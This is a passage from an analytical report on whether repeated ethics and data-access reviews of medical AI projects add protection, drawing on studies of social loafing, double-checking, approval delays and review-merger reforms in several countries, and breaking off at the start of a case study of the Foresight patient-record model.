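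The blind spots are more of a worry in AI training. The approvers of one project often read the same protocol and impact assessment, and many know little about machine learning. If the research team hasn't realised that its model could reproduce sentences from the doctors' letters, those documents won't mention this risk, and five careful readers may all approve the project.

### A reviewer with a different question

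A second group of reviewers can find defects the first group missed by asking a different question. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review panel handled 41 AI proposals in its first year. It raised concerns about harm to society that a second IRB, like the first, would probably have left aside.

The finding that 58% of researchers felt the panel had influenced their design rests on a very different measure from the finding that 37 local IRBs made no substantive change to the Parkinson's trial protocol. Ravina's team compared documents, while Stanford's figure relies on what researchers said about their own projects, with no comparison group of proposals that had skipped the panel. The panel also saw projects before they were funded, when a design is easier to change than it is after many hospitals have reviewed it. And because the panel was the first body to ask these researchers its question,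 its results can't show whether a second such panel would help.

By this arithmetic, a second layer still catches more harmful projects if it looks for different defects instead of repeating the first review. In the example with 20 harmful projects and a 30% blind spot, one layer misses eight, including six with defects it could never have seen. Adding a second layer of the same kind reduces the number missed to 6.3. Adding a layer that looked only for the defects in the blind spot, and caught 60% of them, would reduce it to 4.4.

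Sometimes the simplest remedy is to change what the existing reviewers read. If the application form asked whether the trained model will leave the secure data environment, and what tests the team will run for memorised text, the first committee might spot defects it could not see before. If it became as good at catching these as it is at catching the rest, it would miss about 14% of harmful projects on its own, while any number of identical layers using the old form would still miss 30%. This assumes that the committee has a member who can judge the answers, including whether the tests for memorised text are adequate.

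## Do reviewers check less carefully when others check too?

Sagan and other critics expect reviewers to take less care when others check the same project. Psychologists call this social loafing, and have measured it among students, nurses and people who inspect images or monitor machines. Experiments on ethics or data access committees appear scarce, so any estimate for them has to come from studies of other kinds of checking.

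### Bystanders in an emergency

The best-known evidence concerns people who hear a stranger in trouble. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, told students at New York University that they would discuss personal problems over an intercom, each alone in a room. The other voices were recordings. In one, a man mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to choke and beg for help. Of the 13 students who thought nobody else could hear him, 85% went for help before his voice cut out. So did 62% of the 26 who thought one other person was listening, and 31% of the 13 who thought four others were.

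A victim needs only one listener to act, so these figures don't show that a victim is worse off in a crowd, though people often read them that way. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. The chance is 86% for two listeners at 62% each, and 85% for a single listener. By the time the voice cut out, five listeners were about as good as one, but they were slower. After 45 seconds, a victim with one listener had about an even chance of having been helped, while a victim with five had no chance.

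Later research made the effect look smaller. In *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), Fischer, Krueger and colleagues combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, and by less when the emergency was dangerous or the bystanders were not strangers. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and South Africa. An average of 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, but in 91% of the conflicts at least one person stepped in to calm the conflict or help the victim. Each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%.

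Committee members should be more dependable than these bystanders because they have accepted a duty to review, have days or weeks to do it, and often know one another. But everyone in Darley and Latané's experiment heard the seizure and only had to decide whether to act, whereas a reviewer who skims an application doesn't know there is anything to act on. The experiment is a better model for a committee member who has noticed a defect and is deciding whether to raise it, like the IRB members Stark found reluctant to reopen a shared consent form.

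Students who thought others were listening said afterwards that this had not affected what they did. Committee members who say they never rely on other people's approvals may be sincerely mistaken in the same way.

### Inspecting what a partner has inspected

Searching for faults is closer to what reviewers do. In the two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), by the Berlin psychologist Dietlind Cymek, participants monitored an automated process while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who believed that only the pair's joint result counted made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, two such partners did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

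Adding a second person usually still helps even if each partner finds 25% fewer failures than they would alone. If partners made their errors independently, a pair would find more failures than one person working alone, unless that person found more than 89% of them. So if the experiments detected no advantage for pairs, either the people working alone were already very good, the partners tended to miss the same failures, or the advantage was too small to detect.

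*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports more reassuring results from a task modelled on breast screening. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, which appeared in one image in ten, and had to ignore the letter F. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second of two inspectors. In the first experiment, with 60 people, neither inspector could see the other's marks, and both searched as long and as thoroughly as people working alone. Someone working alone found 40% of the targets. Together, two partners marked 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two people who each find 40% independently.

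In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a very reliable partner. Cymek had scripted these marks and left all nine targets in the last quarter of the images unmarked. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Of the nine unmarked targets, second inspectors found 3.1 on average, people working alone found 3.2, and pairs found 6.1. Relying on a partner therefore barely reduced the number of targets that second inspectors found. Real pairs might behave differently, because Cymek formed each pair afterwards by combining the results of two people who had never worked together.

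Workload may explain why the results differ. In earlier experiments that Cymek ran with Dietrich Manzey, participants checked the quality of chemicals while handling two other tasks. Second checkers checked much less than people working alone when they could see a reliable partner's ratings, but not when the ratings were hidden. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both versions. Volunteers with a dozen applications to read before a meeting may be more like these busy participants than like people who had only one thing to look for.

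People can also check less carefully without spending less time. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects on images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot arm had apparently inspected first. The robot's marks were correct for three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3, about 22% fewer. Yet both groups searched for the same length of time, uncovered nearly all of each board and rated their own effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the people working after the robot looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw. If reviewers do the same, a committee can't detect it from the hours spent on an application.

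The robot and the person together would still have found about 98% of the 96 defects, as long as the person didn't remove correct marks. The robot marked 91, and its partner found an average of 3.3 of the 5 it missed. People working alone found about 80% of the defects. A second checker can be less attentive than usual and still add something when the first one is good.

Cymek also describes an older experiment in which people checked documents, the closest of these tasks to committee work. The second checker spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. In another study, people inspecting copper parts did equally well whether or not they had heard that their colleague was highly experienced, perhaps because they could see that this colleague caught only 66% of the flaws. Seeing a partner's mistakes seems to keep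 people alert. A data access committee can't see the ethics committee's mistakes from an approval letter.

Reviewers in the third layer could also be less likely to notice a harmful project because they hardly ever see one, even if they never think about the other layers. People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 projects, only about four in every thousand that reach the third layer are harmful, which is roughly the rate of cancer in breast screening.

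### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a child receives it. In an independent double check, each nurse verifies the drug, the dose and the patient without hearing the other's answers.

In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The hospital's policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses, and nurses carried one out for 36 (1%). For another 92.5%, two nurses checked, but one first gave the other some of the details, such as the name of the drug, even though the policy explained step by step how to keep the checks independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a record of a completed double check does not show that the second nurse checked independently. The same is true of a second approval in a research project's file.

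Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they completed a required double check and 71 when they did not, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. Only 231 doses lacked a complete check, so the comparison is imprecise and compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error with a double check to 21% higher odds.

When a second check was optional, nurses asked for one on about a quarter of doses. These doses had fewer errors, 29 per 100 compared with 37, although almost none of the checks were independent. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask, perhaps because they felt unsure. The doses may have differed in other ways, but a second check may be more useful when someone has a reason to want it than when it is required every time.

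*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to say that two checkers are better than one. None of the studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an opinion article critical of the practice, cites a study of 4,417 children in which errors and deaths did not increase over 40 months after mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines ended.

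*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports the best test of truly independent checks, a simulation trial from March 2026. In the trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines with errors planted among them, and each nurse worked with both single checks and independent double checks. Single checks caught 66% of the errors and double checks caught 78%, but double checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

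If both nurses had been as careful as a nurse working alone, and had made independent errors, they would have caught 89% of the errors. The pairs achieved about half of that possible gain over a single nurse. Experienced nurses gained the most, catching 63% alone and 83% in pairs. Among nurses with under five years' experience, pairs caught 67% and single checkers 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. These newer nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when acting as the first of two checkers, which suggests they were relying on the second checker.

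### When one refusal won't change the outcome

Some approvers may check carefully, find a problem and still approve because they expect the project to go ahead without them. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) reports an experiment on this kind of reasoning, which offered people €10 to let a mouse die. Of the 252 participants, mostly students, 124 each decided the fate of one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight without knowing what the others chose, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. A significantly larger share took the money in the groups, and no group saved its mice. Participants were more likely to take the money when they thought their own choice was less likely to decide the outcome. They learned afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment.

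A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer, and people again behaved more selfishly in groups. The difference grew when they repeated the experiment. In a version where members chose one after another, hardly anyone gave up the money after learning that someone before them had taken it.

The voting rule in these experiments is nearly the opposite of the rule in a series review, where a single refusal is enough to protect everyone. It is closer to the situation of the five English hospitals, because the team can still train a harmful model even if one refuses. The last hospital to decide may see little point in refusing once the others have agreed. The effect could well be smaller among hospitals than in the experiments, because Falk and colleagues offered people cash to do something many consider wrong, whereas most reviewers gain nothing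 directly from an approval. It should be smaller still for an ethics committee whose refusal would stop the whole project.

### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening is better suited to second checks than most hospital wards are. Two radiologists read the same images, in many programmes without seeing each other's conclusions, and look for one well-defined thing. They can eventually find out whether a woman had cancer, whereas an ethics committee rarely learns whether a project it approved harmed anyone.

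Even so, the results that Cymek reviews are mixed. In some studies, two readers detected slightly more cancers than one, while another study found no difference. In another, false alarms outweighed the additional cancers found. In a Dutch study, blind second readings detected slightly more cancers than non-blind ones but also led to slightly more false alarms. None of these studies measured the radiologists' effort, so a small benefit from the second reader could mean that readers relied on each other or that both overlooked the same faint signs.

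Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether every mammogram needs two human readers. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists in this group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and did 44% fewer readings.

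Results from early 2026 added the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, some of which the radiologists may have missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group, so the AI group met the trial's standard for being no worse. Most women could therefore safely do without a second human reader when software took over part of the work. The trial did not compare one radiologist with two when no software was used, so it doesn't show that the second reader was useless.

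Regulators could sort research projects in the same way, with one reviewer for most and two for the riskiest, but the sorting would depend on human judgment about risk. Developers can train screening software on images from women whose diagnoses are known, but nobody has a comparable collection of research applications labelled by whether the project later did harm.

### How careless reviewers would have to become

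Critics say that extra layers add little, and sometimes that they even make people less safe. How much less careful would reviewers have to become for that to be true?

In the earlier example, one layer misses 40% of harmful projects. If three layers each catch a share d and make independent errors, together they miss (1 − d)³. For three layers to do worse than one, each reviewer's detection rate would have to fall by more than half, from 60% to below about 26%.

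Extra layers backfire more easily when they all share a blind spot. In the earlier example, no layer can detect 30% of harmful projects, and a layer working alone misses one in seven of the detectable ones. Three layers do worse than that if each misses more than about 52% of the detectable projects, because the cube root of one seventh is about 0.52. Each would then catch under 48% of the detectable projects, or about 33% of all harmful ones.

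The table gives these thresholds for different numbers of layers. It also shows the layers' combined detection rate if each caught 45% instead of 60%, a drop of one quarter like that found in the monitoring experiments.

| Layers | Threshold for each layer, independent errors | Threshold for each layer, 30% blind spot | Caught together at 45% each, independent errors | Caught together at 45% each, 30% blind spot |
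|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 44% | 70% | 61% |
| 3 | 26% | 33% | 83% | 67% |
| 5 | 17% | 23% | 95% | 70% |

If each layer caught a quarter fewer harmful projects because others were also checking, every one of these groups would still catch more than a single layer working alone. The gain would be smallest for two layers with a shared blind spot, which would catch 61% of harmful projects together, compared with 60% for one layer alone. If each layer still wrongly blocked 10% of sound projects, adding the second layer would catch about one more harmful project in every 5,000 applications and block about 440 more sound ones. That wouldn't make patients less safe, but it would be very hard to justify.

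The larger losses in the evidence come from unusual conditions. In Darley and Latané's experiment, 85% of students responded when alone and 31% did with four others, which is almost exactly the threshold at which five people together do no better than one. But those students faced a sudden emergency, not documents to review. If loafing explains the whole shortfall in the nursing trial, it cut each nurse's detection rate by about a fifth. The loss is smaller if the two nurses also tended to miss the same errors. Losses like these support the complaint that layers add less than their number suggests, but they give much weaker support to the claim that three or more layers leave people worse off than one.

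That claim is also doubtful because an extra layer cannot let more harmful projects through than before if only the later reviewers relax, although it can add very little. The group can do worse only if the earlier reviewers also relax because they expect somebody to check after them. First inspectors in Cymek's image experiments searched at least as long as people working alone. But the newer nurses did worse as first checkers, so the danger is real for some people. It may be greatest for an ethics committee that knows a data access committee, a security team and five hospitals will review the project later.

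In this invented example, the shared blind spot lets through far more harmful projects than the loss of effort does. With three layers, fully careful reviewers who share the blind spot catch 70% of harmful projects, and reviewers who also lose a quarter of their detection rate catch 67%. Without the blind spot, the less careful reviewers would catch 83%. A regulator who faced similar figures and could fix only one problem should fix the blind spot.

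### Keeping the second reviewer alert

Some direct evidence supports hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second. In the chemical-checking experiments, second checkers relaxed only when they could see a reliable partner's ratings. But the image experiments found little difference for the pair as a whole, and blind reading of mammograms helped only marginally. A data access committee could record its own view of the application before it opens the ethics committee's letter. The Sydney hospital's experience suggests that asking reviewers to be independent isn't enough, so somebody would have to hold the letter back until then.

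Independent checking can also produce more false alarms. In Cymek's second image experiment, people working alone raised 1.6 false alarms on average, compared with 0.4 for second inspectors who saw a partner's marks. A second committee that does not know the first one's reasons may therefore reject sound projects more often, perhaps over a concern that the first committee had already settled with the research team.

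Expecting individual feedback raised effort the most in the monitoring experiments. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* reports an earlier experiment in which it also reduced loafing. Research reviewers seldom get such feedback, because the harm from a project may appear years later or never come to light. Airports deal with a similar problem by adding fake threats to the X-ray images that baggage screeners inspect. A research regulator could occasionally send committees a test application with known defects, much as Goldman and Katz did, and tell each member afterwards what they had missed.

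For that to work, members would have to write down their own judgments before discussing the application, because a joint decision doesn't show who noticed the problem. People tend to put in less effort when nobody can identify their contribution, so these records might make members more careful even without test applications. Nobody seems to have tested this in a controlled experiment with ethics committees. Volunteers may also resent being graded, and a committee would be worse off if its most knowledgeable member left because of it.

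People also tend to put in less effort when they duplicate someone else's work, which is a reason to give reviewers separate questions. The five data protection officers could divide the impact assessment, with one studying the risk of re-identification and another examining what the trained model might retain. Each hospital would then have to accept the other four hospitals' work on the parts its own officer had not read closely.

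## What repeated review costs, and what happened when reviews were merged

A second committee's review takes some of its members' time, but it is usually a greater burden on the research team, which has to fill in another set of forms and pay its staff while it waits. Several teams have recorded the time and money this takes, and several countries have tried to reduce both by merging reviews.

### What approvals cost two Australian studies

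In 2016, a group of Australian researchers calculated what approvals had cost them on two hospital studies. The National Hand Hygiene Evaluation, an observational study in 50 hospitals, spent about A$348,000 on ethics and hospital approvals, or 38% of its budget. REACH, a trial of better cleaning in 11 hospitals, spent A$25,000, or 2%. That was about A$6,960 per hospital in the first study and A$2,300 in the second.

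Most of the time spent on approvals went to repeating the original application, 75% in the hand hygiene study and 90% in REACH. One ethics committee wanted 30 printed copies of the paperwork, over 7,000 pages in all, although it knew that another committee had already approved the study. By contrast, two of the 50 hospitals asked the team not to apply for ethics review because they thought it would be a waste of time.

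The figures of 38% and 2% are too far apart for either to be quoted as the typical cost of review. REACH had fewer hospitals, an assistant who handled the approvals, and a team that had learned from the earlier study. The hand hygiene team also estimated its costs afterwards, while the REACH staff logged their hours. Neither figure includes the committees' or hospitals' time, so the full cost was higher. But researchers whose approvals go smoothly have little reason to publish anything about them, so published costs are probably higher than average.

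### Where the days go

The wait for approval can be longer than the time reviewers spend on an application. In New South Wales in 2012, applications spent an average of 77 days in ethics review, according to Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* For 32 of those days, the researchers had the application, presumably to make changes the committee had asked for.

The order of the reviews can matter more than how long any one of them takes. REMAIN HOME, an Australian trial that placed pharmacists in general practices, needed approvals from several ethics committees and from the governance offices of nine hospitals, which check matters like budgets, staffing and contracts. Foot, Scott and colleagues (2018) report in *Ethics and site-specific governance approvals for multi-centre, inter-sector health care research* that the approvals took 230 days, almost a quarter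 of the project's timeline, and required 84 signatures. One hospital still had not approved the trial after it started.

The main hospital ethics review took 78 days, a university's ethics review took 106, and the slowest governance check took 44. The university wanted documents that had already passed ethics review, and the team could not apply for governance approval until ethics approval was final. If the three steps ran one after another, they account for 228 of the 230 days. In that case, running the two ethics reviews at the same time could have saved up to 78 days without removing any reviewers. The university was also changing to a new computer system, which may have slowed its review.

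Reviewers can also be slow to accept someone else's decision. An Irish study of ageing among people with intellectual disabilities needed approval from 48 committees at the organisations that support them. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* (McCausland, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) describes the study's fourth round, in 2019 and 2020. By then most of the committees knew the study well, and 43 agreed to rely on an approval from Trinity College Dublin and a letter about what had changed.

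Most committees answered within weeks, but six of the 48 took between 21 and 47 weeks. Five of those six had agreed to rely on Trinity's approval, which saves little time if confirmation is slow. Of the five committees that insisted on a new application, four approved it within about five weeks.

None of the 48 committees asked for a change to the protocol, and only one wanted different leaflets and consent forms. But the approvals were slow, so at one organisation existing participants could take part in only some of the study and the team could not recruit anyone new.

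Contracts can take longer than ethics review. *Obstacles in establishing a national disease registry in Australia* (Lloyd, Nasir and colleagues, 2023) describes a registry of congenital heart disease that, like the five-hospital project, collects patient records from several hospitals. The contract between the institutions took 283 days, even though the lead ethics committee had already approved the registry. It went through three rounds of comments. The average institution took about 46 days in total to reply, but each round lasted until the slowest institution had replied, so the three rounds took 156 days. Drafting, revising and signing presumably took most of the rest.

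Crosby, Malavisi and colleagues (2023), in *Factors influencing the time to ethics and governance approvals for clinical trials*, studied 150 cases of a hospital or clinic joining a trial, mostly in Australia. The median time from first contact to being ready for patients was 234 days. Ethics approval took a median of 48 days and governance approval 34, together about a third of the total, so making both instant would have left most of the wait in place. The sample may not be typical, because the researchers had to exclude 95% of the cases in a company's database for missing data.

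A project that trains a model on old records doesn't have to recruit patients or train clinic staff, so approvals and contracts probably make up a larger share of its waiting time.

### Counting the lives lost to delay

Some critics estimate how many deaths delay causes. The physician Simon Whitney and the legal scholar Carl Schneider published a method in 2011 and applied it to ISIS-2, a large trial of a clot-dissolving drug and aspirin for heart attacks. American hospitals recruited patients more slowly than British ones, which they attributed to the American requirement for fully informed consent.

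Their method multiplies four numbers:

- the patients each month who could have had the treatment (19,633);
- the share of them whom it would have saved (5.6%);
- the length of the delay (8 months);
- the share of doctors' practice that would have changed (75%).

They estimated 6,538 lives. Multiplying the numbers Hunter prints gives about 6,597, but rounding would explain the difference if the second figure was originally 5.55%. City Journal's *Unblocking Medical Breakthroughs*, an opinion article that favours reform, gives a range of 3,600 to 10,000 for the same trial.

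The delay came from asking patients for proper consent, which one committee could have required as easily as forty. So even if the figure of 6,538 is right, it doesn't measure the effect of repeated review. Hunter argues that researchers should get proper consent whether or not a committee requires it, so we shouldn't blame regulation for the time consent takes.

He also points out that ISIS-2 was an unusually successful trial. When a treatment turns out not to work, delaying its trial causes no deaths. An estimate of the harm caused by review in general has to average over the failures too, and most research doesn't produce anything like a new heart attack treatment.

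Hunter's remaining objection is that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so the total amount of research hardly falls. This is convincing for an established group that can apply for its next study while it finishes the last one, but less so for people hired to do one study. REACH had to keep paying its staff through the wait, and both it and the hand hygiene study had to ask their funder for more time. Hunter accepts that some lives may be lost to delays that serve no ethical purpose, and names review by several committees as a source of delay to remove.

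The method is still useful with more modest numbers. Suppose the university team's readmission model has a one in five chance of working and being used by the hospitals, and would then prevent two deaths a month. If duplicate reviews delay it by four months, the delay would lead to an expected 1.6 deaths (2 × 4 × 0.2). If the hospitals could buy a commercial model that was half as good in the meantime, the figure would be 0.8. These numbers are invented, but they show why duplicate review of a single project rarely leads to thousands of deaths, and why the deaths could still add up over hundreds of projects.

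However, the method leaves out the harm that review prevents. Deciding whether a review is worth keeping requires estimating that harm too, and the evidence on it is poor. Hunter cites a study of ethics committees' letters to applicants, in which most of the harms the committees seemed to have prevented were fairly minor.

Whitney's *Python's Embrace* applies the same reasoning to the SUPPORT trial, arguing that doctors knew less about how to save premature babies while regulation delayed the trial. If he and the federal regulator that faulted the trial's consent forms are both right, 23 committees delayed the study and still missed its main ethical problem.

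### What the reforms merged

Each of the reforms below was supposed to remove duplication. They removed quite different things.

| Reform | What it merged or replaced | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| US single review, 2018 and 2020 | Separate ethics decisions by American institutions in most federally funded studies | Contracts, local legal questions and each institution's duty to participants |
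| Australia's mutual acceptance, from 2013 | Separate ethics decisions by public hospitals | Each hospital's governance check, and ethics review at some private hospitals and universities |
| UK combined review, required since 2022 | Separate applications to an ethics committee and the medicines regulator for drug trials | Both bodies' assessments, and preparations at each hospital |
| Finland's Findata, 2020 | Separate permissions from the holders of linked health records | Ethics review where other rules require it, and each holder's work of extracting its data |
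| Germany's Health Data Use Act, 2024 | Uncoordinated supervision by several data protection authorities | Ethics review and the hospitals' own decisions |
| European Health Data Space, mostly from 2029 | Separate negotiations with data holders | A decision in each country that supplies data, and ethics review where national law requires it |

In December 2014, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, proposed having one IRB make the ethics decision for all the American sites in a study. Medtech Insight reported in *NIH Proposes Using Single IRB to Streamline Research* that the agency expected the change to reduce duplicated work and speed up research. The policy took effect in January 2018, and a similar requirement in the Common Rule followed two years later.

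Under the rule in eCFR's *Cooperative Research*, each of the other institutions remains "responsible for safeguarding the rights and welfare of human subjects", so a hospital that has given up its vote still has a good reason to keep asking questions.

The NIH also paid for SMART IRB, a standard agreement under which one institution accepts another's review. According to the research that McCausland and colleagues review, many institutions adopted it but needed time to learn the new division of work. The same research describes single review as hard to put into practice in both the United States and Australia. This is weak evidence on speed because it comes mostly from accounts of individual studies rather than a comparison of similar studies under the two systems.

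The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has moved more slowly. Its *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed a similar requirement for the research it oversees, including company trials without federal money. The proposal was still not law in July 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access Payment* (2026). BioCentury's *Tracking FDA’s TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) notes that the formal process can take more than a year. In August the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports the FDA's work, listed a "Single IRB Rule" under final actions and guidance, but did not make clear whether the FDA had issued it.

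The FDA and the institutions would also have to decide who chooses the IRB, who checks state law and who keeps the records. Ropes & Gray notes that the existing rules already raise these questions. The health department plans meetings on both hospital contracts and IRB reform, which suggests it doesn't expect single review alone to remove the delays.

A project that trains a model on de-identified records needs no IRB approval, so American single review would make little difference to it. If the doctors' letters still contained names and the project had federal money, one IRB would review it instead of five. Each hospital would still have to agree to hand over its data.

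Under the UK's combined review, a team applies once to run a drug trial. The medicines regulator and an ethics committee each assess the trial on different questions, and the team gets one decision. The regulator reported that its pilot had halved approval times and brought forward the first patient's recruitment by 40 days. Hospitals and teams in a pilot may be keener than most, but the result suggests that a country can save time without removing either review. Under a similar arrangement, an AI project could send one application to the ethics committee, the Confidentiality Advisory Group and the data access committee.

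### Australia after it merged ethics reviews

Australia is the best example of what happens to the approval layers that a reform leaves in place. In 2013, four states began accepting one another's ethics decisions on clinical trials. The scheme later expanded to other research on people. Every state and territory had joined by late 2020, but hospitals kept their governance checks.

The heart registry needed only one ethics decision for its 11 hospitals. Lloyd and colleagues found that governance approvals then took between 9 and 291 days, with a median of 108. The team sent the governance offices 411 emails and 226 documents. Two hospitals in New South Wales asked for a total of 13 documents, while two in Western Australia asked for 69, partly because only the New South Wales offices could look up the approved forms in the lead committee's computer system.

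Governance offices reopened some of the ethics questions. The lead committee had already allowed the registry to collect old records without consent, but one governance office wanted the committee to state which section of the national guidelines it had relied on. In REMAIN HOME, a hospital asked for changes to the patient information sheet, which then had to go back to the ethics committees. A governance office that makes such requests is reviewing the ethics again, though it isn't called an ethics committee and doesn't have the membership of one.

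But some of the slowest checks may have been useful. Hospitals that wanted a further data agreement took an average of 187 days to approve the registry, compared with 34 for the others. A project with patient records needs to settle how the data will be transferred and who can use them, and an ethics committee may not have looked closely at either question. Lloyd and colleagues suggest putting the usual data clauses into the main contract, so that the hospitals still settle these questions, but together instead of one by one.

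Crosby and colleagues found that sites that accepted other committees' ethics decisions were ready for patients after a median of 230 days, compared with 236 at sites that did not. The difference was statistically significant in their main analysis, which adjusted for factors such as the type of trial, but not when they repeated that analysis without 19 cases whose finishing dates were estimated. Mutual acceptance may have saved more time on some studies, but a six-day difference is a small gain for a national reform.

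Governance checks were faster at sites that published guidelines on the scope of the check and at sites that sorted applications by risk, though this may be because well-run offices are more likely to have such rules. Deadlines still look worth trying, since none of the governance offices in the registry study told the team how long they expected to take. England's 35-day opt-out rule prevents open-ended waits, but it treats silence as agreement, which doesn't show whether anyone has checked the data.

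American officials nevertheless admire Australia. Ropes & Gray quote the health department's claim that Australian trials begin within 70 days of submitting the final protocol. The earliest-phase trials in Crosby's sample took a median of 160 days. Much of the difference may arise because Crosby's team counted from the first contact with a site, which can be long before a protocol is final.

### One permit for linked records

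Reforms of data access are more relevant to AI training than reforms of ethics review, because training usually needs records from several holders. Finland has gone furthest with such reforms. Since 2020, its data permit authority, Findata, has decided on requests to combine health and social records from several public bodies. Before that, researchers had to ask each body separately. Findata also gathers and links the data, replaces direct identifiers and places the result in a secure environment.

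The law gives Findata three months to decide on a complete application, with extensions in some cases, and normally another 60 working days to deliver the data. Applications piled up in its first years, and researchers complained about its fees and the cost of approved environments. Because all applications go through one national authority, a slow decision there delays access to all the records, whereas one slow hospital among five that decide separately may delay access only to its own.

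It would be hard to tell whether Finland's merger made patients safer or less safe, because the same law tightened the rules on where researchers may analyse the data. If leaks became rarer, the secure environments might be the cause. For an AI team, these environments may also matter more than the number of permits, since somebody still has to decide whether a trained model can be taken out of them.

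Germany coordinates reviews without merging them into a single decision. Under its Health Data Use Act, in force since March 2024, one data protection authority can take the lead on research that crosses state borders. This could spare a project from conflicting legal advice, but ethics committees and hospitals still make their own decisions. The Act also set up a national office to help researchers find and apply for data, and it lets hospitals use their own patients' records for research without consent under certain conditions. It is too recent for a good before-and-after comparison of waiting times.

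The European Health Data Space will require every EU country to have a health data access body that issues permits for purposes including training and testing algorithms. The body will normally have three months to decide, which can be extended by another three. Approved users will work in secure environments, and patients will be able to opt out. A team that wants records from five countries can submit one application, but it could still face five decisions because each country decides about its own data.

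Most of the rules on research use apply from March 2029, so nobody can yet say how well they work. SHAIPED, an EU-funded project with partners in 11 countries, is working out how developers of AI medical devices should go through the new bodies. It runs until 2028 and has a budget of €4 million. Findata's experience suggests that the bodies' staffing will matter at least as much as their legal deadlines.

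### What a single committee could miss

Merging reviews removes disagreement from the record, useful or not. Hunter describes a study in five countries whose New Zealand researchers felt that an overzealous ethics committee had held them back. He notes that the committee could equally have been the only one to spot the risks. If a committee elsewhere had decided for everyone, nobody would have had reason to ask whether the New Zealand committee was overzealous or right. Single review would also remove the wide variation that Green and colleagues found among veterans' clinics, but it wouldn't change the study's actual risk.

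Merging reviews may also lose local knowledge, and American rules make some allowance for this. According to Hurley's *FDA Proposes New Rule on Cooperative Research to Harmonize with Common Rule*, the Common Rule makes exceptions to single review when the law, including tribal law, requires more than one review, and when the federal agency behind the research decides that a single IRB isn't appropriate.

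The Irish study is a fair test of how much local committees add, because its committees belonged to organisations that support people who may find it hard to consent or object, where local review should matter most. Of the 48 committees, 47 asked for no changes to any document. But they had seen the study three times before, so they may already have raised their most useful objections. The result is a good reason not to repeat a full review at every round, but a weaker reason to skip the local committees the first time.

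Foot and colleagues propose a compromise for hospital governance. A lead officer would check one application for a whole network of hospitals, and each hospital would then review it quickly on a standard form. A hospital that wanted to refuse or change the project would have to give detailed reasons. In the five-hospital project, staff could use the local review to mention that their emergency department had closed halfway through the ten years. The process would also leave a record of disagreements for the other four hospitals.

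Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these mergers changed how well people were protected, and waiting for harms to appear would be a slow way to find out. In the earlier example with a shared blind spot, a single committee approves 8 harmful projects per 1,000 applications and two identical committees approve about 6.3. Researchers would need to follow roughly 38,000 applications under each system to detect that difference reliably. At the UK's 2025 rate of 3,990 studies a year, that would take nine or ten years before the merger and as long again after it, even if every harm came to light. A regulator could learn more in a few months by sending applications with planted defects through both systems.

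## How the Foresight patient-record model passed through its approvals

Foresight is an AI model that predicts the next events in a patient's medical history. Researchers at King's College London and University College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, nearly the whole population. The groups that advise the health service on who may use its records never reviewed the project, because it came under a 2020 umbrella approval for COVID-19 research. About three weeks after the researchers announced their work, general practitioners objected and NHS England, which runs the health service and controls access to the records, paused the project.

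### What the researchers built

Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson (2025) explain in their slides, *Foresight*, that the team turned each medical history into a sequence of codes for medical events, the patient's age and the passing of time. The Foresight model learned to predict the next code, much as a chatbot predicts the next word in a sentence. By generating many possible futures for one patient, it can estimate the chance of any outcome in its vocabulary of about 40,000 codes.

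The model is small by current standards, with 243 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and training took four days on eight graphics processors. The records covered November 2018 to December 2023. The slides give a total of about 8 billion medical events, while NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives over 10 billion. Two companies, Amazon Web Services and Databricks, supplied computing power, but NHS England says neither could see the data or the model.

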